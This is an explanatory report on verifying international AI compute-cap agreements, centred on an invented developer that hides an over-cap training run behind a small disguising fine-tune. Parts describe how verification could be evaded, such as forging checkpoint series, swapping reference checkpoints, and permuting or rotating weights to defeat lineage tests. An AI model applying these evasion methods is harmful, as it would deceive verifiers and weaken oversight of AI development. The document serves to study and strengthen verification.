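# Detecting a fine-tune meant to disguise how a declared AI model was trained

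## What a disguising fine-tune is and what a verifier is asked to find

A disguising fine-tune is extra training meant to make a finished AI model look like the product of a smaller training run than the one that made it. The idea comes from work on international agreements about AI. Some proposals would cap the computation used to train a model. Such a cap needs a verifier, a party that checks what developers declare. A developer who broke the cap could submit the model with a false account of its training. An expert might still work out the real history from the model's internal numbers, so the developer has a motive to alter them first.

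### An invented case

Take an invented developer who declares a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments into which software cuts the training text. To turn the two figures into an amount of computation, researchers use what Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls the standard formula, C = 6ND. N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The 6 is the approximate work per parameter per token: two operations to run the text through the model and four to work out how each parameter should change. The declared run therefore comes to

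6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is just under a cap of 10²⁴. The real run used 60 trillion tokens and cost 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before declaring the model, the developer fine-tunes it on another 50 billion tokens, chosen to make it resemble the product of a 15-trillion-token run. That step costs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the real run.

Real models have numbers close to these. The smaller of the two models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B has 8.2 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The same formula puts the LLM-jp-4 model and Qwen3 8B on opposite sides of the cap.

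| Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP by 6ND | Against a cap of 10²⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared run (invented) | 10 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | under |
| Real run (invented) | 10 billion | 60 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | over |
| Disguising fine-tune (invented) | 10 billion | 50 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | far under |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | under |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | over |

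The two real models are files of about the same size. Anyone who holds such a file can count the parameters, so a developer can hardly lie about the parameter count, N. The number of training tokens, D, exists only in the developer's records, and some developers never publish it. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 but has disclosed no total for the later Qwen3.8. In the invented case, the developer lies only about D.

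Alibaba finished training Qwen3 8B by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. Applying the 6ND formula to the small model leaves out the computation used for the larger one. A developer could hide computation there as well, but the invented case does not cover this.

### The cap and what it covers

The 10²⁴ FLOP cap comes from a proposed treaty that no government has adopted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting the development of superhuman AI. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had the same general aim. The 2025 text would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs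 above 10²³ FLOP, and would require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. "Post-training" here means training after the initial large run, but the draft also uses the word for any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Those older models are the main target of the 10²³ limit.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeats all three numbers, but they are provisional. MIRI has written that it is not tied to them, and the draft lets the treaty's technical body revise them. They are also strict compared with existing law. Rahman lists thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ for California's SB 53. Crossing either threshold triggers duties such as safety evaluations or incident reports, but neither law bans the training itself.

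In the invented case, the draft forbids the real run outright. It allows the declared run if the developer reports it in advance, with code, data and an estimate of the FLOP, and inspectors from the United States and China approve it in writing. The disguising fine-tune is a factor of three below the monitoring threshold. If it counts as a separate run, as the draft's definition of post-training suggests, the developer doesn't need to report it or get approval. The offence would then be the 60-trillion-token run and the false statement about it, and the fine-tune itself would appear lawful.

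Chip monitoring would probably miss the fine-tune too. The largest cluster that the draft leaves outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, which are data-centre chips made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues calculate that this cluster needs 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the fine-tune would take about two days and the real run more than seven years. Monitoring therefore has a fair chance of catching the big run, and most verification proposals concentrate on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes.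 One goal of these checks is to confirm that developers produced their trained models in the way they claim, and the invented developer lies about this. None of the six layers consists of examining the finished model by itself.

Such an examination matters most when the other layers of verification leave a gap. With inspectors on site, the developer would have to show them one training run and submit a model produced by another, on undeclared chips. Deception would be easier under an agreement that relied on written reports, and more of the evidence would then have to come from the model itself.

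### Weights, fine-tuning and traces

Nearly all of a language model's parameters, called weights, are entries in large matrices. They start as random numbers. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, software feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual token more likely. The LLM-jp-4 model in the table went through 3.5 million of these updates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training.

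Fine-tuning continues the same process from an existing checkpoint, usually with much less data and a narrower aim. Developers routinely use it to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. For example, JD.com pretrained its model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning on example answers, optimization towards preferred answers, and large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. A disguising fine-tune uses the same methods as this ordinary post-training and differs only in its purpose.

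Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can work through a low-rank adapter. With an adapter, the developer freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072 to train. The developer can then merge the product into W and delete the adapter, leaving a file that looks like any other.

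Anyone who holds the earlier weights can still see the change. Subtracting them from the declared weights, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference. If the fine-tune was a merged adapter of rank 16, every matrix in that difference has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding. The earlier checkpoint is called the reference checkpoint, and much forensic work assumes access to one. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a method for finding data that would have the same effect as the data behind a fine-tune. The method assumes that the weights from before the fine-tune are available and that the optimizer and number of training steps are known. In the invented case, the most revealing reference would be the checkpoint from the end of the 60-trillion-token run, which the developer has a strong incentive to withhold.

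Without a reference, the verifier must rely on signatures, which are measurable properties of finished weights that vary with how the developer trained them. Zhang and colleagues studied one in the matrix that holds a row of numbers for each token. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rows that no text can ever select had a typical length of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens, so training had visibly changed the rows it used. Between those extremes, the measure is coarse. For that model, the token frequency they inferred from the weights matched their estimate from public text only to within a factor of four, which is as large as the difference between training on 15 trillion tokens and 60 trillion. Their method also estimates only how common a token was relative to others, which is easier to estimate than the total amount of training.

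Other properties do change with the total, though not always in one direction. *Diffract* (2026) tracked the overall size of weight matrices during pretraining and found that it peaked at around 100 billion tokens, so a single measurement could match two different points in the same run.

A disguising fine-tune would have to move properties like these towards the values that a 15-trillion-token run produces. It would also have to preserve most of what the model gained from the extra 45 trillion tokens, or the developer would lose the benefit of cheating. Whether 50 billion tokens could do both is unknown.

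### Three findings

If a verifier reports that something is wrong with the declared model, the report could mean that the weights changed after the declared end of training, that the developer did not declare the change, or that the developer made the change to disguise the earlier training. People easily confuse these claims, which need very different proof.

Imagine three developers, each of whom fine-tunes a 10-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens:

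- Developer A pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, taught the model to follow instructions, and declared both steps.
- Developer B did exactly the same and left the instruction tuning out of the declaration, perhaps because the form did not ask about it.
- Developer C is the one from the invented case, with 60 trillion tokens to hide.

All three changed their weights, each using 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. B and C failed to declare the change, and only C was disguising anything.

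Proving that the weights changed is the easiest task. Given a trusted checkpoint from the declared end of training, the verifier subtracts its weights from those of the model being checked, and any difference beyond rounding error shows a change. But this test is of little use because nearly every released model has had ordinary post-training, so it would flag almost all honest developers along with C.

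To show that a change was undeclared, the verifier also needs a declaration complete enough that an omission is informative. Current practice falls well short of that. Developers usually describe an open model in a model card, a short public document, and *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that such cards may leave out even the checkpoint from which a fine-tune started. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) adds that whoever redistributes a model can falsify its card, and that models already released lack the training transcripts (records of data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) that a stricter check would need. The treaty draft also requires no report of runs below 10²² FLOP, so neither B nor C has broken its rules by not reporting the tuning. For a finding of undeclared tuning to count, an agreement would have to require developers to declare all post-training, however small.

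Purpose is the hardest of the three to prove, because the weights reflect the effect of a fine-tune but not the reason for it. The verifier could try to show that the change moved several signatures towards the declared run, but ordinary post-training presumably moves signatures too. Someone would first have to measure by how much, using control models whose declarations are known to be honest. C can make purpose even harder to prove by mixing real instruction data into the 50 billion tokens, so that the fine-tune has a genuine use as well as a hidden one. The stronger evidence would then probably lie outside the weights, in internal messages, logs, or the staff interviews that Baker and colleagues propose.

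Proving the disguise would show the verifier that C was hiding something about the earlier training. The verifier would still need other evidence to establish the figure of 60 trillion tokens, which is the number that matters for the agreement.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that disguises training compute by fine-tuning and then tries to detect the disguise. No one can therefore give a detection rate for C or say how often a detector would flag A. The available evidence comes from related problems, each of which differs from this one in an important way.

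The closest existing work is on lineage testing, which checks whether one model descends from another, often because someone suspects a licence breach. *Training Leaves Traces* validates its test under common post-training, and *TokenPrint* compares 32 models whose relationships are mostly documented. Both deal with the kinds of changes that honest developers make. In a licence dispute, the accuser also normally owns the parent model and can produce it, whereas in the case of a disguising fine-tune, the accused holds the parent.

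Researchers who study unlearning, where a developer trains a model to lose specific knowledge, test whether traces of that knowledge survive. Others study models that have been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Both kinds of change resemble a disguise in that a small amount of training is meant to undo the effect of a larger amount. But they target particular knowledge or behaviour, and traces of how much training a model has had may be spread through its weights differently.

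Work on training transcripts approaches the problem from the developer's side. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) certify a run using quick behavioural fingerprints and occasional challenges in which the verifier replays part of the training. They tested this on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, so the invented model is five times larger than their largest. The method also needs the trainer to take part, which C might willingly do for a run unrelated to the submitted weights. The opponent may also be much stronger than any in these experiments, since Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states are the ones trying to defeat verification.

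## Getting a reference checkpoint that can be trusted

What a verifier can establish about a declared model depends on which other weights it can compare with the declared ones. It may have none, a public model that looks like an ancestor, or checkpoints that the developer handed over. In the best case, it has checkpoints that the developer can no longer change, because the developer registered a fingerprint of each during training or the chips saved a copy.

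| What the verifier holds | Tests that can run | Change after the declared end of training | Change left out of the declaration | Purpose of disguise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared weights only | Signatures | Suspicion at most | Suspicion at most | Out of reach |
| A public model suspected as ancestor | Independence and lineage tests, weight difference | Provable as a change since the public model | Provable if the declaration omits that ancestor | Weak hints |
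| Checkpoints supplied by the developer | The same, plus comparison of successive checkpoints | Provable only if the checkpoints are genuine | Provable only if the checkpoints are genuine | Weak hints |
| Checkpoints committed to, or captured from chips, during training | The same, against a fixed reference | Provable | Provable if the agreement requires a full declaration | Partial support, with control models and outside evidence |

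With only the declared weights, the verifier can't compute a weight difference, because it has no earlier checkpoint to subtract. It can still measure signatures and check whether they fit a 15-trillion-token run, but a poor fit would justify little more than questioning the developer. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which monitors fine-tuned models through the weight difference, lists the need for the base model's weights as a limitation.

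If a declared model was secretly fine-tuned from a public one, the verifier can use the public model as the reference. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Qwen3 8B, which was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, and declares the result as a new model trained from random weights on 10 trillion. The verifier can download Qwen3 8B and test whether the declared model descends from it. A positive result would show that the declaration is false, whatever the fine-tune was for. The public file is also a good reference because many people hold copies, so nobody can change it unnoticed. This method doesn't work in the invented case, because Developer C never published the 60-trillion-token parent.

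A verifier can do more with checkpoints from the developer. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests whether the updates between checkpoints reveal harmful fine-tuning. Its method uses only weights and scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless runs. Measuring only the size of the update scored between 0.64 and 0.74. But the researchers trained these models themselves, so every checkpoint was genuine, which a verifier who gets the files from the accused developer can't assume.

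### When the developer picks the reference

Call the weights at the end of C's real run W. The disguising fine-tune adds a change δ, and ordinary instruction tuning then adds a change τ, so C declares W + δ + τ. With W as the reference, the verifier would recover δ + τ and could look for the disguise in it. C instead supplies W + δ, labelled as the end of a 15-trillion-token run. The subtraction becomes

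(W + δ + τ) − (W + δ) = τ,

and every test on the weight difference now examines ordinary instruction tuning. The trick costs C almost nothing, since it only requires saving a file at a different moment. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) reports the same failure in an audit for removed refusals and concludes that trust must rest on a hash signed by the publisher or on lineage attested by hardware.

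Asking for more checkpoints makes the lie harder to maintain. C can hand over genuine checkpoints from the first 15 trillion tokens of the real run. But another 45 trillion tokens of training separate the last genuine checkpoint from the declared weights, and that gap would presumably look much larger than one produced by 50 billion tokens of tuning. To hide the gap, C would have to forge a series of checkpoints that leads gradually from the genuine ones to the disguised one. Nobody appears to have tested how convincing such a series could be. If C can prepare the series after the verifier asks for it, C can also adjust it until it passes every published test.

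### Commitment by hash

A commitment takes away that preparation time. It works as follows:

1. At an agreed point, say after every trillion tokens, the developer saves a checkpoint. It contains the weights and, if the verifier may later want to rerun part of the training, the optimizer's internal state and the position in the data.
2. Software runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
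3. The developer sends the number to the verifier, or posts it on a public ledger, where it gets a date. The checkpoint itself stays with the developer.
4. Later the verifier asks for the checkpoint, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one on record.

Each checkpoint of the invented model holds about 20 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter, so 15 of them take about 300 gigabytes. A developer with many checkpoints can commit to all of them at once with a Merkle tree. Software hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. To open one checkpoint out of a thousand, the developer reveals that file and the ten or so hashes that connect it to the root.

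A match proves that the developer had exactly this file by the recorded date. It doesn't show how the developer made the file, whether the declared model descends from it, or whether another run took place elsewhere. C could finish the 60-trillion-token run in secret, forge a series of checkpoints, and then commit to one each week while pretending to train, and all the hashes would match. Catching this requires retraining short segments between the committed checkpoints to check whether each one leads to the next.

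The timing of the commitment matters for the same reason. In *OVIG* (2026), a provider trains a model to a public specification and, after training, posts the Merkle root of its saved states. This stops the provider from swapping states once it learns which intervals the auditors will check, but the provider still has the whole training period to forge them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that developers also commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights will result. He adds that this is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour produces much of the data.

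Both ends of the committed series also need to be checked. Shavit would have developers generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known random number generator. Otherwise C could present a heavily trained model as a random starting point. The last commitment must also match the submitted model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that their own protocol lacks this check, so a trainer could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another, which is almost exactly what C wants to do. A simple fix is to compare the end of each segment with the start of the next, and the end of the last segment with the submitted model, but they left this for a full implementation. They tested their system on models of at most 500,000 parameters and didn't implement the ledger commitments.

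Another drawback of their design as a source of references is that the trainer, to save storage, deletes every checkpoint the verifier doesn't select for checking. The verifier can still use a deleted checkpoint's hash to expose a substitution, but can't compute a weight difference without the file. An agreement would therefore have to name the checkpoints that developers must keep.

Liu and Sharma have come closest to a working chain at a useful scale. At every update, their software projects each weight matrix onto a small set of fixed directions, hashes the result, and includes the hash of the previous record in the next one. The verifier applies the same projection to the final checkpoint and looks for the result in the chain. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with this system. They also tried to cheat the system by changing a 100-million-parameter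 model's behaviour while holding the projection constant, and the check caught every attempt shown in their plots. The verifier needs the initial weights, and the fast version assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it is a strong one to make about a state.

If the chain held from random weights to submission, C could no longer submit the disguised model. C's best move would then be to actually train a model on 15 trillion tokens, declare that one, and use the larger model in secret. The verifier would have to look for undeclared chips and undeclared models instead.

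### Snapshots taken by the chip

Under Shavit's main proposal, the developer would not choose the checkpoint. In a large run, each chip holds only a slice of the weights. Firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, would interrupt the work at random moments, copy the slice to the developer's storage and hash it. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each interruption. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips for tampering, read the hashes, and ask the developer for the matching slices and a training transcript that accounts for them.

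C would most want to withhold a reference snapshot from late in the real run. C could refuse to produce the file behind the hash, but Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Even a single slice of the snapshot might be enough for a weight comparison, since the verifier could test it against the matching part of the declared model.

Only snapshots taken after a run passes the cap are incriminating, and the invented run uses 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP beyond it. For a run with about that much computation beyond the cap, on a stock of 100,000 H100s, Shavit estimates that roughly 3,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding a relevant snapshot within 30 days. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days and that the developer trains on monitored chips, but he acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware would also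 have to locate the weights in memory, and nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling.

Researchers have since made progress on that last problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes work by Gargiulo and Kulp, who identified training from the electric current a chip draws, with 97% accuracy on model families absent from their classifier's training data. It also cites Rahman and Tajdari, who reached 98% using readings from the chips' own sensors. These methods could help expose a hidden training run, but they don't capture the model's weights.

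No one appears to have published a working system for taking these snapshots. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed still needed years of research and development. They also described a secure processor that would attach to existing chips and could save snapshots of their memory, and they thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimated a cycle of six to ten years for custom verification chips. That includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, which explains at least part of the difference between the two estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, describes a version in which the developer logs the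 snapshots, which again raises the problem of who controls the reference.

### Running the tests without handing over the weights

Even an honest developer may refuse to give its weights to a rival state. The tests need the declared model and the reference checkpoint in one place, but the verifier doesn't have to own that place.

One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. The developer would load both checkpoints, and the program would check their hashes, run the comparison and release a verdict. Baker and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail result reveals very little about a model. An enclave could also hide the test from the developer, who could otherwise keep fine-tuning the model to pass it.

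Enclaves already exist on commercial AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used them to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and related security technologies, and warn that fixing the problem properly could require replacing millions of chips. The pilot shows that cooperating parties can use enclaves, but C would have the chips in its own building and a strong motive to break the enclaves' security.

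An enclave could also protect the reference during training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design for privacy-preserving training in which the enclave keeps the trusted copy of the model while an ordinary chip does the heavy computation. The enclave rechecks a hidden sample of steps and releases the final model with a certificate. If the same enclave also hashed the checkpoints, the developer could not substitute one before it was hashed.

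Shavit's alternative is a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and disconnected from every network. Baker and colleagues still list such clusters as something yet to be built, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". But both papers are considering clusters that would rerun training or other AI work. Subtracting one 20-gigabyte file from another and analysing the result takes only one ordinary server, which two governments could vet much more easily.

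Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove cryptographically that a computation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data, would remove the need for shared hardware. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, existing systems can handle models of about 13 billion parameters, but only for a single pass through the model or a single step of adapter training. The fastest takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass at that size, and a training run has millions of steps. Their own design would check sampled steps against hashes published during training. They expect a proof of concept in about 36 months and aim for a training overhead of roughly 2 to 10%, but they have not yet measured the overhead, and they list 13 open problems. The design covers only pretraining of dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, and not the reinforcement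 learning that follows. Proving the difference between two committed checkpoints should take far less computation than proving a whole run, but none of the systems they review can do this.

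## Testing whether two checkpoints are related and which came first

With the declared model and a second checkpoint on the same machine, the verifier can test whether the two share an origin by comparing their weights. Every model starts from random weights, and even long training leaves traces of them. Outputs are a worse guide, because separately trained models of the same design often behave alike. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that the next-token predictions of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than did those of two models that started from other random weights.

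### The independence test

The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random initializations. The p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if that were true. The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models trained on identical data from different starting weights count as independent, as does a model trained from fresh weights to imitate another's outputs. The test therefore can't detect computation that a developer hid in a larger model used for distillation.

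To measure that probability directly, someone would have to retrain one of the models many times, each time from new random weights. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using a symmetry of neural networks. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block contains a small network with thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units. These units can be put in any order. For example, swapping units 3 and 8, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the model's outputs.

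Random initialization makes every ordering of the units equally likely, and common training methods apply the same rule to every unit. Shuffling the units before training therefore gives the same finished weights as shuffling them afterwards, so a shuffled copy of the finished model is exactly as probable as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable, and each one can be used in place of a full training run. Exceptions, such as a method that sets each unit's learning rate according to its position, are rare in practice.

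The basic version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models are, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random and measure again. Do this 99 times.
3. See where the original measurement ranks among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any rank when compared with its 99 shuffled copies, so it comes first with a probability of 1/100. If the second model descends from the first, unit 17 in one still resembles unit 17 in the other. Shuffling destroys that resemblance, so the original comes first. With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and a test at that threshold would still flag one unrelated pair in a hundred. Reducing that rate to one in a million would take 999,999 copies.

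Zhu and colleagues therefore built a faster version that needs no copies. Each hidden unit has a row of incoming weights. The test compares every row of the first model with every row of the second by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It then finds the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity. Every pairing is equally likely if the models are independent, but if they are related, row 1 pairs with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on, with few exceptions. The Spearman rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order, and a standard formula converts it into a p-value.

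A block with only 5 hidden units shows how this works. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible pairings, so two unrelated models match in the original order with a probability of 1/120, or about 0.008. Suppose instead that the best pairing swaps two neighbouring rows. The Spearman correlation is then

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

Of the 120 possible pairings, four have exactly one swap of neighbours and one has none, so the probability of a result at least this good is 5/120, or 0.042. Real blocks are far larger, with 11,008 hidden units each in Llama 2 7B.

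Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks, and each gives a separate p-value because its units can change order without affecting the other blocks. Fisher's method combines these p-values by adding their logarithms. It relies on the fact that unrelated models rarely give small p-values in several blocks at once. For example, two blocks with p-values of 0.042 each give a combined p-value of about 0.013.

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B design, or 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Row matching gave every related pair a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what their software could represent. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The method also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

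One of the related models, a mathematics model called Llemma, received 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. C's disguising fine-tune is only a fifteenth as long. Ordinary training on that scale would probably not hide a relationship, though nobody trained Llemma to hide one.

A test like this could also raise false alarms about models that happen to follow the same recipe. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which isn't surprising among so many. C's declared run is over 800 times longer than the longest run tested, but that shouldn't matter for the exact tests, because the proof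 holds for any length of training.

The proof also requires only one of the two models to have been trained in the ordinary way. If the verifier uses a well-documented public model as that one, the p-value still gives the false alarm rate, however an honest developer trained the other. But a high p-value is weak evidence that two models are unrelated, since a developer can produce a high p-value on purpose.

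### When someone has rearranged the weights

The exact tests compare hidden units in the order in which the file stores them. After the fine-tune, C could shuffle the units of every block, which takes no training and changes no output. This is a function-preserving transformation, and Zhu and colleagues list six of them:

- reordering the hidden units of a block;
- reordering the coordinates of the vectors that pass between blocks;
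- rotating those coordinates;
- rotating the query and key matrices, which the model uses to decide which earlier tokens to attend to;
- replacing the learned scales in the normalization steps and compensating in the neighbouring matrices;
- multiplying one matrix of a block by a constant and dividing another by it.

They then disguised Llama 2 7B with such changes and compared it with the original. Row matching gave 0.517 on the weights and 0.323 on the hidden units' values, as would be expected for unrelated models. An earlier fingerprint by Zeng and colleagues, built to withstand simple rearrangements, also failed. Its similarity scores were close to 1 for ordinary fine-tunes but about 0.1 or lower for the disguised copy.

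The test relies on how most current models compute a block's hidden units. Each unit has two rows of incoming weights, one in a "gate" matrix and one in an "up" matrix. The model computes a value from each row, passes the gate value through a fixed function, and multiplies the result by the up value. Anyone who moves a unit must therefore move both rows together, or the outputs change.

The verifier runs the same text through both models and pairs their hidden units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. Suppose C has reordered five units as 3, 5, 1, 2, 4. Both pairings will recover that order, and their agreement shows that the models are related. In unrelated models both pairings are arbitrary, and two arbitrary pairings of five units agree with probability 1/120.

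This version detected all the related pairs, including the disguised ones. It gives no exact p-value, because nobody has proved that the two pairings are independent in unrelated models, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were close to the even spread that true p-values would have. Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own test by replacing each of the 32 blocks of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, in turn with a new block trained from scratch to imitate it. The value for the replaced block never rose above about 10⁻²⁶. But each attack left the other 31 blocks unchanged and trained the new block only to imitate the old one, whereas C could replace more than one block and also train the replacements to evade the test.

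The same method works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test matched each of the smaller model's 28 blocks to one of the larger model's 32. A verifier with access to the larger model could use this to detect that a developer had cut a declared small model from an undeclared large one.

*Training Leaves Traces* describes another method, which doesn't require running text through the models. It uses the product M = W_out W_in, where W_in is the matrix that leads into a block's hidden units and W_out is the matrix that leads out of them. Shuffling the units turns W_in into PW_in and W_out into W_outPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. Since PᵀP is the identity, M stays the same. Scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor also leaves M unchanged.

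Training gives all such models a component along the identity matrix, whether or not they are related, so the product alone would be misleading. The method therefore subtracts the average of M's diagonal from each diagonal entry, leaving what the paper calls a centered residual signature. It then compares two models' signatures block by block and averages the similarities into a score, which is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

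The score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, whether or not the models had been rearranged, but the benchmarks are small. One uses two parent networks, neither of which is a language model. Another uses eight language models of about 30 million parameters, only three of them in the final test. The largest models with known ancestry are ten public checkpoints that the researchers compared with Llama 2 7B. Two chat models derived from Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 and 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had much more training, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

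There is also a disagreement between the two papers about rotations. A rotation of the coordinates between blocks would change the signature, as *Training Leaves Traces* acknowledges. It argues that the trick isn't available in models such as Llama, because their normalization steps multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, and a rotation would mix the coordinates. But Zhu and colleagues prove that one can get around this by absorbing the scales into the next matrix before rotating. If R is the rotation, Γ the diagonal matrix of learned scales and the new scales are all 1, the product becomes

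RᵀMΓR,

which generally has a different signature. Nobody appears to have run the test on models rotated in this way, but it would probably fail. Until someone does, gate and up matching is the safer choice against a deliberate disguise.

Spectral fingerprints compare the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in its main directions. Reordering or rotating a matrix doesn't change its singular values. In the comparison in *Training Leaves Traces*, spectral fingerprints scored only 0.73 on the small language models, where guessing would score 0.5. Rescaling the hidden units of the simpler networks lowered the score to 0, meaning every unrelated model looked closer than every descendant.

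C could also accept some damage to the model. In an experiment in the same paper, an optimizer changed a small network's weights to lower its lineage score while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the originals. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated network raised the network's loss (its average error) by 1.5%, and getting the score reliably below that level raised the loss by 12%. No one has reported how much damage this would do to a large language model.

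An agreement could partly solve this problem by requiring developers to submit weights without reordering them after training. An honest developer would then pass the exact test against its own committed checkpoint, and a developer who failed would have to explain why. The rule would do little against someone hiding a public ancestor, because they would have a strong incentive to break it.

### Which checkpoint came first

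None of these tests shows which of two related models came first. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared file on C's servers and establish that it is related to the declared model. If the declared model came first, the file may be a later experiment. If the file came first, and it isn't a checkpoint from the declared run, then C's claim that it trained the declared model from random weights is false. Both may also descend from a third model that C is still hiding.

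The distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, so two files alone give little evidence of which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) adds a third checkpoint from the same family, called a witness. In the simplest case, fine-tuning a parent p with updates u and v produces two children, i = p + u and j = p + v. The verifier has p and i without knowing which is the parent, and uses j as the witness.

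From the parent, child i lies in the direction u and the witness in the direction v. Different fine-tunes usually move the weights in unrelated directions, so the cosine similarity between u and v is close to 0. From child i, the parent lies in the direction −u and the witness in the direction v − u. These two directions are usually much more similar, because both contain −u, which reverses i's fine-tuning. The test therefore computes, for each of the two candidates, the cosine similarity between the directions to the other two checkpoints, and names the candidate with the lower score as the parent.

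Two quantities decide whether the rule gives the right answer. One is the alignment ρ, the cosine similarity between u and v. The other is λ, the length of u divided by the length of v. The overlap seen from the parent is simply ρ. Seen from the child it is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ),

and some algebra shows that this is larger than ρ, as the rule requires, exactly when ρ is less than λ/2.

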